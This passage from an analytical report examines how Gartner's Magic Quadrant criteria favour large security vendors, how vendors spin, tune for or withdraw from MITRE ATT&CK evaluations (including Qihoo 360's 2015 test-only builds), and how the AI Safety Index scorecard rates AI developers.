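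| Secure access service edge (SASE) platforms | The same services combined with network management | One of five customer counts, such as 250 enterprise customers | Gartner, July 2025 |

Some of the other conditions also favour large vendors. An SSE vendor had to deliver its service from at least 20 sites worldwide, with five in each of three regions. A SIEM vendor needed formal partnerships with at least ten major technology companies and evidence of marketing in at least two regions. A startup with a better way to detect attacks might need years to meet these conditions.

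But the thresholds favour established products more than large companies, which do not qualify automatically. Gartner left Cisco off the SSE chart because its main product had too few customers and seats. It also left off Microsoft, despite its "very large customer base", because its product lacked required features. Gartner dropped IBM from the SIEM chart for purely functional reasons. A vendor with only 100 enterprise customers could qualify for the SASE chart if that number had grown by 50% in a year.

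### How much of the score depends on size

Size can also raise the score of a vendor already on the chart. Of Gartner's fifteen criteria, six could plausibly favour a larger company whose product is no better: overall viability, sales execution, market responsiveness, marketing execution, operations and geographic strategy. Gartner's write-ups support this for some of the six. In the 2025 endpoint chart, Gartner listed market share as a strength of Trellix, a larger vendor, and lower market share as a weakness of WithSecure, which it also called "a comparatively small company". CRN's *Fortinet Joins SASE ‘Leaders’ Palo Alto Networks, Netskope, Cato* (2025) quotes Gartner's view that Fortinet's viability was above average, mainly because of its corporate financial health.

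All of these criteria except geographic strategy belong to the Ability to Execute axis. Counting a High weight as 3, Medium as 2 and Low as 1 gives a rough estimate of their share of that axis.

| 2025 chart | All five criteria | Viability, marketing and operations only |
|---|---|---|
| SIEM | 71% | 35% |
| Endpoint protection | 63% | 31% |
| SASE platforms | 60% | 27% |
| SSE | 57% | 29% |

The wider count is probably too high, because small vendors can also do well on sales and responsiveness. About half of the sales criterion in the SASE chart, for example, concerns price and value. The narrower count is probably too low, because Gartner cited market share under responsiveness. Small vendors have a better chance on the Vision axis. In the SIEM chart, Gartner gave a High weight to market understanding, product strategy and innovation, none of which requires a large company.

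Rewarding size can make sense. A buyer that spends a year installing a SIEM system has good reason to care whether its supplier will still exist in five years. But buyers who read "Leader" as a judgment of the software will give size more weight than they intended.

### Thresholds that rise with the market

A vendor that qualifies once may have to keep growing to stay on the chart. In 2024 the SIEM threshold was $75 million in revenue or 200 customers, according to Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Security Information and Event Management*. A year later it was $85 million or 500 customers. Gartner said it raised the requirements because some larger vendors had joined the chart for the first time. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among that year's four newcomers. Critics describe much the same process, in which the arrival of large vendors makes it harder for small ones to qualify.

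Nine vendors left the SIEM chart in 2025, whereas Spotlight recorded no departures in 2024. But size alone explains at most three of the exits (Devo, Odyssey and Venustech). The other six failed the functional requirements, and three of those (Logz.io, NetWitness and OpenText) also failed the commercial ones. One of the six, LogRhythm, had merged into its competitor Exabeam, which then discontinued LogRhythm's cloud product.

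The revenue threshold rose by 13%, while Gartner says the SIEM market grew by 17% from 2023 to 2024, so a vendor that kept pace with the market would have stayed above the threshold. The customer threshold rose by 150%, which mattered most to vendors with many small customers. In endpoint protection, the minimum rose from 7.5 million endpoints in 2025 to 10 million in 2026. A vendor with 8 million had to grow by 25% to stay on the chart, while Gartner expected the market's revenue to grow by about 14% a year.

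Appearing in one chart can also help a vendor in later ones, even if its sales don't grow, because clients are more likely to ask about vendors they have already seen in a chart. To qualify for the SSE chart, a vendor had to rank among the top 20 in Gartner's Customer Interest Index, which draws on client inquiries, searches on Gartner's website, mentions in customer reviews, Google search trends and social media. In the SASE chart, Gartner also used the number of client inquiries about a vendor, including inquiries about shortlists, as an indicator of marketing execution.

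### From the chart to a sale

Gartner promotes the charts as a way to "narrow vendor options at scale". Knox (2024) writes in *Gartner 101 for Cybersecurity Startups* that many corporate buyers shortlist the vendors in Gartner's reports by default. He has run marketing at several security startups and now advises others, so he has seen many sales from the vendor's side, but he gives no figures. Buyers' own accounts of what influences them are mixed.

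Even if the charts determine shortlists, some smaller vendors may gain more from them than the largest ones. Suppose that, without a chart, a famous vendor would be on 80 of every 100 shortlists and two little-known vendors would each be on five. A chart that includes the famous vendor and one of the little-known vendors might put the famous one on 90 shortlists and the little-known one on 30, and reduce the excluded vendor to two. The excluded vendor loses, as critics predict, but the little-known vendor on the chart gains 25 shortlists and the famous one gains ten. The effect on concentration depends on how many buyers already know each vendor, which cannot be inferred from the thresholds.

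### The Cool Vendor award and startup funding

The most relevant statistical study measures funding from investors rather than sales. In *From Signalling to Endorsement*, Klus (2020) examined Gartner's Cool Vendor award, given to young companies that Gartner considers innovative, impactful and intriguing. He compared 88 winners in financial technology that had complete data with similar companies that had not won. He matched each winner with one company from a pool of 3,530 by propensity score, the estimated likelihood of winning given a company's age, number of employees and headquarters country.

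The winners had typically raised about twice as much money as their matches (a difference of 0.707 in the natural logarithm of total funding). The difference was statistically significant but imprecise, with a standard error of 0.333 and a 95% confidence interval from about 6% more funding to almost four times as much.

Before matching, the winners had raised nearly four times as much as the other companies. Matching on three basic traits therefore removed about half of the difference on the logarithmic scale. Investors also consider sales growth, the founders' record and product quality, and an analyst choosing a Cool Vendor might too. Matching on those traits as well could have reduced the difference further or eliminated it.

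Timing is another problem, because total funding includes money that winners raised before the award. Klus tried to address this by removing the 41 winners that raised more money afterwards. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, which he took as a sign that winners had not simply been well funded before the award. But only 47 winners were left, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Any difference that did remain must have predated the award, since these winners raised nothing after it.

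Klus also found that many winners raised a large part of their money after the award. This is only weak evidence that the award helped, because growing startups often raise larger sums in later rounds with or without an award. Klus acknowledged that he could not be certain the award caused the higher funding.

His 21 interviews with executives of winning companies give some idea of how the award might work. Many thought it gave them credibility, but relatively few could connect it to particular results. One marketing director recalled a couple of potential customers who got in touch after seeing the news. Another said the benefit faded within a year. One founder didn't know what a Cool Vendor was and had to find out, after nearly missing the email announcing the award.

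One interviewee, who managed relations with analysts, described a "frustrating cycle" in which customers do not ask about a startup until analysts discuss it, but analysts want enough customer inquiries before they do. The founder who nearly missed the email said that analysts take an interest once a company has revenue and momentum. Both comments support the critics' claim that recognition builds on itself, but they also suggest that analysts choose companies that are already succeeding.

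### Where the 84% survival figure comes from

University of Edinburgh Business School's *Tech startups urged to contact analysts early* reports that 84% of startups highlighted in leading analysts' publications survived four years, compared with an average of 50%. The announcement attributes the figure to "startup-specific research" but does not name the study or describe its sample.

The figure is not a result of the university's own 2022 survey, which the announcement was publicising. That survey had about 500 participants, including startups, investors and analysts, and University of Edinburgh Business School's *The State of Startups and Industry Analysts* does not list the figure among its key findings. A single survey could not have measured survival anyway, because companies that had failed would not have answered.

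Even if the figure is accurate, it may be weak evidence of the effect of publicity, since a startup has to survive long enough for an analyst to notice it. Suppose that 100 startups open and 20 fail in the first year, 15 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in the fourth, so that half survive all four years. If analysts pick at random from the 65 still open after two years, 77% of their picks will survive to the end of the fourth. If they wait until the end of the third year, 91% will. An 84% survival rate could therefore arise even if analysts had no skill and their publications had no effect.

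The concern is realistic because, in the survey, the startups that analysts had mentioned were seven years old on average, and only 19% of all the startups had been mentioned within three years. Two specialists in analyst relations started the research, and two companies that sell analyst-relations products sponsored it, though the university says the sponsors had no influence. The specialists and sponsors all stand to gain if startups believe that contact with analysts improves their chances.

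### A fairer comparison

No published study isolates the effect of analyst ratings on concentration in the security market. The simplest way to estimate part of that effect would be to compare vendors just above and just below an inclusion threshold. A SIEM vendor with $86 million in revenue is probably much like one with $84 million, but only the first qualifies on revenue. If vendors just above the threshold grow much faster, inclusion is a likely reason.

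Suppose vendors with revenue of $75–80 million later grew by 9%, those with $80–85 million by 10%, those with $85–90 million by 16% and those with $90–95 million by 17%. Growth increases by one percentage point from each band to the next, except at the $85 million threshold, where it increases by six. The extra five points would be a reasonable estimate of the benefit of inclusion.

Real data would be messier. A SIEM vendor below the revenue threshold can still qualify with 500 customers, and one above it can fail on features. Vendors that know the threshold in advance may hurry to close deals before the cut-off date, so those just above the threshold may have more determined sales teams. Only a few vendors are close to the threshold in any one market, so a researcher would have to combine data from many charts over several years. Most of the revenue figures needed are private, though Gartner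 collects them from the vendors it considers.

The comparison also would not show whether a place among the Leaders helps Microsoft outsell the other vendors on the chart, because it would measure only the effect of inclusion on vendors near the minimum size. To study the effect of a Leader position, researchers could run an experiment in which security chiefs draw up shortlists after seeing charts that differ only in one vendor's position.

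### Who decides what counts as a market

A market definition can exclude a vendor that meets the size requirement. To appear in the SASE chart, a vendor had to supply all five core functions itself, from network management to control of cloud applications. A specialist that supplied only one of them could not qualify, even if its product was the best available, so a combined chart favours companies that can afford to build or buy the whole set.

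Elizabeth Pontikes, then at the University of Chicago, studied how such categories develop by analysing every electronically produced Magic Quadrant since 1999. According to Influencer Relations' *Understanding how analysts’ categories shift*, she believes Gartner borrows terms from vendors and turns them into categories. If she is right, vendors shape the categories they have to fit into. The same article describes the process as political, both inside the analyst firms and among the vendors that lobby them, and notes that Gartner once caused controversy by dropping Oracle and other vendors from a chart.

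Gartner has created, merged and retired categories of security products. According to Knox, it retired its category for secure email gateways in 2019, after customers moved to cloud email and attackers found ways around the older products. In the early 2000s it had combined antivirus software, personal firewalls and intrusion prevention into endpoint security. More recently it published its first chart of cyberthreat intelligence technologies, according to Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Cyberthreat Intelligence Technologies* (2026).

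A startup has little power to create a category by itself. Knox says Gartner will not recognise a category until several vendors have many customers and hundreds of millions of dollars in annual recurring revenue. Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, told Knox about advising a company to adjust its story and its technology to fit a category Gartner was considering. That advice may have helped the company win attention, but it also gave it a reason to become more like its competitors.

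### Other reasons for consolidation

Security vendors would probably be consolidating even without analyst ratings. Gartner estimated in 2025 that Microsoft and CrowdStrike held about 40% of the endpoint protection market, which was worth $15.7 billion in 2024. The estimate is for a single point in time, so it does not show whether concentration was rising. The vendors they outsold were on the chart too, so being on it cannot explain the two companies' lead over them.

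Bundling is a more direct explanation for market concentration than rankings. Gartner reported in 2025 that security chiefs were turning to packages from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike that combine SIEM with other products under one licence. It also warned that Microsoft's SIEM can cost more than competing SIEMs when handling data from other companies' products. A customer that already uses Microsoft's tools therefore has a financial reason to buy its SIEM too, wherever Gartner places it on the chart.

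Vendors also buy one another. Forrester's *The Tech Exec's Guide To Decoding Cybersecurity Vendor Performance* reviewed the earnings calls of the ten largest security vendors and found that every one had built or acquired an integrated platform. It also noted Google's record purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company. Constellation Research's *Constellation ShortList™ Security Information and Event Management (SIEM)* reports that the SIEM market is still consolidating as vendors expand their platforms through acquisitions.

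Many buyers want fewer suppliers because each extra product means another contract and console and more integration work. In July 2025 Gartner reported that client interest in buying SASE from a single vendor had nearly doubled in a year. It estimated in its endpoint report that 20% of organisations buy related attack detection and response tools from their endpoint vendor.

These causes are partly connected to the analysts, who also advise buyers on how many suppliers to have. In the endpoint report, Gartner told midsize organisations to choose a small, highly integrated set of tools over the best product of each kind. In the SSE report, it warned that Visionaries, which often lack the resources of Leaders, are likely acquisition targets and carry a slightly higher risk of disruption for customers. Forrester was more cautious about consolidation and advised buyers to assess the risk of relying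 on one vendor and diversify if necessary. An analyst firm could therefore affect concentration through its general advice even if it placed every vendor fairly.

### When recognition helps a small vendor

The best counterargument is that unknown companies need an introduction more than famous ones do. In the Edinburgh survey, 79% of analysts said they worked with startups specifically to recommend innovative ones to buyers. This is self-reported, but some of the analysts' publications support it. In its SIEM report, Gartner explained what Anvilogic, Panther and Hunters were each good for, although all three were too small for the chart. Knowles (2025) reported in *Graylog named in 2025 Gartner Magic Quadrant for SIEM tools* that Graylog joined the chart only two years after it launched its security product.

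Gartner also has formats for younger markets. It created a chart for emerging markets in mid-2024 because, according to Rockhold, its existing guides were often too slow to evaluate vendors in fast-moving categories. The Cool Vendor award requires much less revenue and far fewer customers than a Magic Quadrant. Knox says the award helped four of his former companies raise money at higher valuations, reach shortlists or close sales. But he adds that Gartner rarely chooses non-clients, so the startups least able to pay for analysts' time may also be the least likely to win.

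Recognition can also lead to a small vendor's acquisition. In June 2023 Gartner published a report on a new category of tools for investigating attacks on cloud systems and listed Gem Security as an example. It named Gem a Cool Vendor that October, and Wiz bought the company the following March for $350 million. Two decades earlier, Sygate persuaded Gartner to combine several categories into endpoint security and ranked first in the new category's first chart. Symantec, which had ranked lower, then bought Sygate.

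Knox presents both acquisitions as successes, which they were for the startups' owners. He does not show that either buyer acted because of Gartner, and good products attract buyers anyway. Still, a higher profile may bring a startup to the attention of large competitors as well as customers, and each time a competitor buys a startup, the market has one fewer independent vendor.

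## What hands-on product tests show about gaming and withdrawal

A vendor too small for a Magic Quadrant might still show how well its product works through a hands-on test, in which a laboratory attacks the product and records which attacks are detected. A test should also be harder to influence than an analyst's opinion, because a product either raises an alert or does not. The best-known tests of security software are the ATT&CK Evaluations, which MITRE has run since 2019. Vendors prepare for them and quote the results selectively, and several of the largest have recently stopped taking part.

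### How MITRE tests a product

MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that runs security programmes, some of them for the US government. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), 12 to 15 MITRE staff work on the evaluations. The main annual round covers endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on computers, raises alerts about suspicious behaviour and can block it.

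Each round imitates real attackers. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's own account of the programme, describes three teams. One studies how the attackers have broken into organisations, another builds tools like those the attackers used and runs them against a simulated company network, and the third works out what a good product should detect.

MITRE tells vendors in advance which kind of attacker it will imitate and gives them a list of the techniques in scope. But vendors "don't know which techniques we are going to choose" from the list, Lex Crumpton of MITRE told Dark Reading. Each vendor installs its own product on the test network and works with MITRE's staff during the test. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest* (2025) calls this "a kind of open-book test".

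MITRE's 2023 round took four days, according to Cynet's *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* (2023), a security vendor's guide to reading the results. MITRE ran one attack scenario on each of the first two days and recorded what the product detected. On the third day, the vendor could change its settings and try again to detect what it had missed. On the last day, MITRE tested whether the product could block attacks.

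The retest corrects for mistakes in setting up the product, but it also gives the vendor a second chance that no real attacker would allow. MITRE labels every detection that depended on a change of settings, so readers can exclude them.

The 2023 scenarios had 19 steps, such as stealing passwords or moving to another computer, which MITRE divided into 143 sub-steps. It recorded one of five results for each sub-step:

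- **None:** the product missed the activity.
- **Telemetry:** the product recorded the activity but did not flag it as suspicious.
- **General:** the product flagged the activity without explaining it.
- **Tactic:** the product also indicated what the attacker was trying to achieve.
- **Technique:** the product also explained how the attacker was doing it.

The last three count as "analytic coverage". MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* shows that vendors can comment on their results before MITRE publishes them. Anyone can then read the results, but MITRE does not rank the vendors or give them overall scores. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* calls the exercise collaborative and says it should motivate vendors to improve. SC Magazine's *How the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations Work* says the purpose is to show how a product works rather than how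 well it works.

### How several vendors can come first

The MITRE ATT&CK evaluations don't rank products, so vendors do it themselves. In 2022 SentinelOne was the only vendor to report 108 detections out of 109, according to Techzine. But TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022), which also promoted a webinar by the vendor Cybereason, credited Cybereason with the best results in the evaluations' history. The next year Palo Alto Networks was the only vendor to claim a "perfect score", while CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported 100% coverage by also counting activity that their products had recorded without raising an alert.

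Cynet's guide explains how such claims can coexist. Vendors usually count a step as "detected" if their product caught any of its sub-steps. A vendor whose product caught only one sub-step in each of the 19 steps could therefore advertise 100% detection despite missing 124 of the 143 sub-steps (87%). Cynet found that one vendor claimed 100% detection when its product had caught only 67% of the sub-steps. Cynet competes with the vendors it criticises, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

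Two invented products show how the choice of measure can decide the winner.

| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with at least one detection | 19 of 19 (100%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Sub-steps recorded | 120 of 143 (84%) | 135 of 143 (94%) |
| Sub-steps flagged as suspicious | 100 of 143 (70%) | 130 of 143 (91%) |
| Total alerts | 40 | 900 |

Product A's vendor can truthfully advertise perfect detection and the fewest alerts, and Product B's vendor can truthfully advertise the best coverage. A buyer with a small security team might reasonably prefer A, and one with a large team might prefer B.

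Vendors can also choose whether to report their results from before or after they changed their settings. In 2023 one vendor's analytic coverage rose from 78% to 98% after it changed its settings, and another's rose from 96% to 100%. Cynet says these vendors advertised the higher numbers without mentioning the changes. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* argues that detections from retests should not count towards a product's effectiveness, because a security team can't rerun an attack it missed.

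The figures for blocking attacks are also less exact than they look. The 2023 test had 13 attack sequences with a total of 129 steps, and MITRE stopped each sequence as soon as the product blocked something. A simple percentage therefore gave the same credit to a product that blocked the first step of a sequence and one that blocked only the last. In 2024 MITRE used shorter sequences, which showed in more detail what each product could stop.

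MITRE's data are public, so anyone can check a vendor's claim against them, which is impossible with the scores behind Magic Quadrant. But Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many security practitioners struggle to interpret the results, partly because of the volume of data and because MITRE does not say which outcomes are better. Buyers without time to interpret the results may rely on vendors' summaries instead.

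### What changed when MITRE counted false alarms

Until 2024, a vendor could improve its results by making its product more sensitive. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that some products had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario.

If an attacker takes 10 harmful actions on a network while employees take 10,000 harmless ones, a product that raises an alert about every action detects the whole attack, but only about one in a thousand of its alerts is genuine. A product that catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions and raises 20 false alarms is far more useful, since 8 of its 28 alerts are genuine, but a score based only on detections would rank it lower.

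In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity to the test and began counting false positives, or alerts about harmless activity. It also published the number and severity of each product's alerts. Harmful activity is difficult to tell from harmless activity because attackers use ordinary tools. For example, opening a command shell on a Unix computer may be part of an attack or of an administrator's normal work.

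The new measures revealed some very poor results. "Some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates", William Booth, general manager of MITRE's evaluations, told CyberScoop. If those rates are the shares of harmless and harmful activity flagged, an alert from such a product is evidence against an attack, much as TRUSTe's seal was evidence against a website's trustworthiness.

Techzine reports that some vendors chose settings to match MITRE's criteria, including settings that turned background noise into alerts and would soon have overwhelmed a real security team. Forrester warned that vendors claiming 100% had probably used unrealistic settings, quoted only the flattering results or treated the exercise as a competition. But neither named a vendor that had used such settings or described its configuration.

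In *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, Chelmo (2026), a marketing director at the security vendor Exabeam, describes a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product that its vendor has tuned for the test. He alleges that in 2023 many vendors added a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool to their threat data. He gives no evidence for this, but other vendors evidently think tuning is common. Field Effect (2026), a security company, advertises that it takes part without "scenario-specific adjustments".

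The false-positive counts are better evidence than these accounts because MITRE measured them. They show that some products, as the vendors had set them up, would have been almost unusable, but not whether those vendors were chasing a higher score or just had bad products.

By 2025 some products were raising far fewer alerts. In that year's round, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful in each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, according to Forrester's review. The products with fewer alerts did not necessarily detect less, since vendors increasingly combine related alerts into a single case. Forrester describes this as an industry-wide trend, so MITRE's new measures may not have caused it.

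In 2025 MITRE also ran a test that contained only harmless activity, and Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Sophos and CrowdStrike both reported 100% detection that year, but a buyer who compared only those figures would have missed the false positives and the difference of hundreds of alerts between the two. ESET used the new measure to advertise the "lowest volume of incidents and unnecessary alerts".

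### Why large vendors withdrew

Gartner rates every vendor that qualifies for a chart, but MITRE tests only volunteers. Techzine's figures show how many it has lost.

| Round | Vendors | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average of 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | Two-thirds of vendors below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports 30 vendors for 2023, but the trend is the same. MITRE imitates different attackers each year, so the detection results are only roughly comparable from year to year.

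Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part in that year's MITRE evaluation, although it had advertised its MITRE results as recently as December 2024. It said it wanted to focus on product innovation and its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve its own security. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew on the same day in September and gave similar reasons. SentinelOne (2025) said it would prioritise "customer-focused initiatives".

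Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, largely accepted these explanations. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the evaluations take a lot of vendors' time and staff, and that MITRE tries to make each test harder than the last and might have gone too far. An annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed. In a more relaxed account for MITRE, Trifiletti attributes the changes in participation to the programme's "natural tempo" and vendors' other needs.

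Some people in the industry gave a less flattering explanation. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike who used to work at Microsoft, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike took part in 2025, so he was not excusing his employer's absence. If he is right, withdrawing may have helped customers by freeing engineers to improve the product, but nobody has published evidence of what the three companies did with the time they saved.

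Fear of a bad result could also explain a withdrawal, even by a strong vendor. Palo Alto Networks said its product had identified every technique in the previous two rounds, without delays or changes of settings. Another perfect result would have added little to that record, while a poor one would have been news. In an invented example, a repeat success is worth $1 million to a vendor and a failure costs it $5 million. Taking part then pays only if the chance of success is above about 83%, before counting the engineers' time, so a harder test can drive away vendors that expect to do well.

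The three companies did not give up testing altogether. Palo Alto Networks cited results from two other laboratories, SE Labs and AV-Comparatives, when it announced its withdrawal. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists Microsoft among the vendors in a test published in May 2026. A vendor with several tests to choose from can leave one and still advertise independent results, much as a bond issuer can publish the most favourable of several ratings.

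MITRE said it would revive the vendor forum for 2026, and in February it set up an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme (MITRE, 2026). In May Field Effect announced that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations but did not specify which one. ManageEngine, a software vendor, had said in 2025 that it intended to enter the 2026 enterprise round. No full list of participants or results for that round had appeared by the start of December 2026. MITRE had published its results in December in each of the previous two years.

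### What an average near 100% means

An average score can rise because weak vendors leave the test. If six vendors score 95% and 13 score 35%, the average is 54%. If the 13 then leave, the average rises to 95%, although no product has improved.

Techzine thinks this happened in 2025, but departures can't explain the whole rise. If two-thirds of the 19 vendors in 2024 scored below 50%, only six or seven scored above it. Palo Alto Networks says it was one of them, and it didn't take part in 2025. So at least five of the 11 vendors in 2025 had either scored below 50% the year before or, like CrowdStrike, not taken part. Their high scores must have come from better products, better preparation or a test that suited them.

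Preparation is easier when vendors know what kind of attacker to expect. The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a cybercriminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Both are well known, so vendors could study public reports of their methods and write rules to detect them. Customers benefit if the vendor includes those rules in the product they use, and Clancy regards such upgrades as one purpose of the evaluations.

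A product might detect 98% of the methods used by an attacker its vendor has studied for months, but only 70% of those used by an unfamiliar attacker. If the test included only the familiar attacker, the 98% would be accurate for that attacker but would overstate the product's general protection. MITRE could estimate the difference by also testing products against an attacker that vendors had no reason to expect.

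Vendors also entered different combinations of products in 2025. Trend Micro, for example, used its network and cloud security tools as well as its endpoint software, so a customer who bought only the endpoint software should not expect the same results. MITRE dropped one of its seven protection tests because an attacker's changes to login systems were too difficult to distinguish from an administrator's legitimate ones, so no vendor lost points on what may have been the hardest problem.

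Other laboratories also give out many top marks. SE Labs (2025) tested seven products for large companies and gave all of them its highest award, AAA. Five scored 100% on every measure, and the lowest total score was 97%. The products may all have been excellent, or the attacks may have been too easy. Either way, a buyer could learn from the award that the products met a standard, but not which of the seven to choose.

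AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, reports even less about the products that fail. Nine products passed its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), out of what the laboratory calls a large number. It names only those that passed, so a buyer can't tell whether a missing vendor failed or never entered. This protects vendors from embarrassment and probably makes them more willing to take part, but it hides the failures that buyers most need to know about.

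### Products made for the test

Vendors that change their settings in MITRE's evaluations do so openly. More seriously, in 2015 the Chinese antivirus vendor Qihoo 360 gave laboratories a product that behaved differently from the one its customers used.

Qihoo's antivirus software contained four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. Three established testing organisations, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, compared the versions Qihoo had submitted with those it gave the public. Graham Cluley's security blog post *Revealed* reports that every submitted version had an engine from the Romanian company Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. Customers received the opposite settings by default. The laboratories said the default settings gave "a considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false positives, according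 to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015).

The three organisations revoked all of Qihoo's certifications and rankings for the year. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports Qihoo's reply that every Chinese antivirus company adjusts its software for Western laboratories because people in the West behave differently online. That might justify special settings for Western customers, but not for laboratories. Qihoo's claim is also weak evidence that its competitors did the same, since Qihoo had an obvious reason to make its own conduct seem normal. The laboratories' statement accused only Qihoo.

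The laboratories caught Qihoo with the kind of back-check that exposed pollution auditors in Gujarat, comparing software instead of smokestack readings. But Qihoo had put versions with the test settings on pages of its websites that appeared to be public, so a tester who downloaded the software there could still have been fooled. Developers of AI models have also submitted special versions for testing.

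### NSS Labs and testing without consent

A laboratory can avoid testing a version made specially for it by buying the product as a customer would. NSS Labs did this when it got CrowdStrike's Falcon from a reseller. But Falcon's prevention features were off during the test, and CrowdStrike's engineers would probably have noticed if they had been present, as vendors are in MITRE's evaluations.

NSS Labs' antitrust suit against AMTSO and three vendors raised the question of who decides how products are tested. Most AMTSO members are vendors, though laboratories also belong, according to Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, a law firm's summary of the case. AMTSO's testing standard was nominally voluntary, but NSS Labs alleged that vendors used it to organise a boycott.

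A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in August 2019. SearchSecurity reported that NSS Labs had failed to show how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market, as antitrust law requires, or that AMTSO and ESET had taken part in it. Symantec had not contested the conspiracy allegation at that stage, but this was not an admission. As in ZL's case, the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

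NSS Labs filed an amended complaint that October and dropped the case in December. Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019), says NSS dropped the case in response to its second motion to dismiss. NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. The closure is therefore poor evidence that vendors' resistance destroyed the company, although years of litigation cannot have helped.

Vendors had a fair case for common standards, because a badly configured test can do real damage to a good product. But vendors also gain from standards that make tests easier to prepare for, so a body with a vendor majority is not an ideal judge of which tests are fair.

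### Can a test have both consent and surprise?

When a test depends on the vendor's cooperation, the vendor can correct mistakes in the setup, but it can also tune the product for the test or refuse to take part. Testing without the vendor makes tuning and refusal harder, but the laboratory is more likely to set the product up wrongly. Tuning tends to overstate how well a product works, while setup mistakes tend to understate it. If a product would stop 70% of attacks in ordinary use, a well-prepared vendor might get it to 95% in the test, while a laboratory that overlooks an important setting might record 40%.

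SE Labs, a testing company in London, has tried to combine the advantages of both approaches in a new test called PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are taking part, according to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. The attacks began in July 2026 and were due to end in October, with results to follow in January 2027. Vendors supply their own configurations, which makes an obvious setup mistake less likely. SE Labs publishes the method beforehand and tells vendors when the whole test starts and ends, but not when each attack will come.

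SE Labs says it does not allow artificial setups and that vendors should submit settings like those of a typical customer. A laboratory could enforce this rule by buying a second copy of the product through a reseller, installing it with the vendor's standard settings and repeating some of the attacks. Chelmo recommends testing products bought from resellers and says researchers at the University of Piraeus in Greece have done so successfully. If the purchased copy did much worse, the laboratory could ask the vendor to explain the difference before publishing, which would also give the vendor a chance to point out a mistake by the laboratory, like the one NSS Labs made.

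PIVOT's results will also record how far each attack got before the product stopped it. This should distinguish a product that blocks an intruder at once from one that raises an alert but lets the intruder reach other computers. Poireault reports that analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. Both firms sell services to security vendors, so they have some conflict of interest, but they will be checking recorded attacks instead of vendors' descriptions of themselves.

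PIVOT does not solve the problem of withdrawal, because vendors enter by invitation and can decline. SE Labs first ran a private pilot that included Cisco and Trend Micro, but neither is among the five vendors in the public test. Both may have had good reasons for their absence, and nothing suggests that they did badly in the pilot. But a private trial can give vendors a good idea of how they would perform before they commit to a public one.

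Laboratories have a harder time than analyst firms imposing a rule against withdrawal. Gartner can rate an uncooperative vendor from customers' comments and public information, but a laboratory needs a working copy of the software, and the vendor controls the licence. Customers have more leverage over vendors than laboratories do. Gartner lets endpoint vendors choose which public tests to enter, but if Gartner or large buyers named a particular test and asked to see the full results, a vendor would find it harder to stay away.

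## How scorecards of AI companies work and whether companies respond

Several organisations now publish scorecards that rate AI developers' policies, disclosures and governance. A laboratory needs a working copy of a product to test it, but anyone can grade a company's public policies and record. A developer therefore cannot avoid a rating by refusing to take part, though it can still decide how much the rater sees.

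One of the broadest scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute chose the companies mainly for the capability of their models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

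### How the AI Safety Index works

The indicators fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, measures, treats and governs severe risks |
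| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reporting, positions on AI laws |

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

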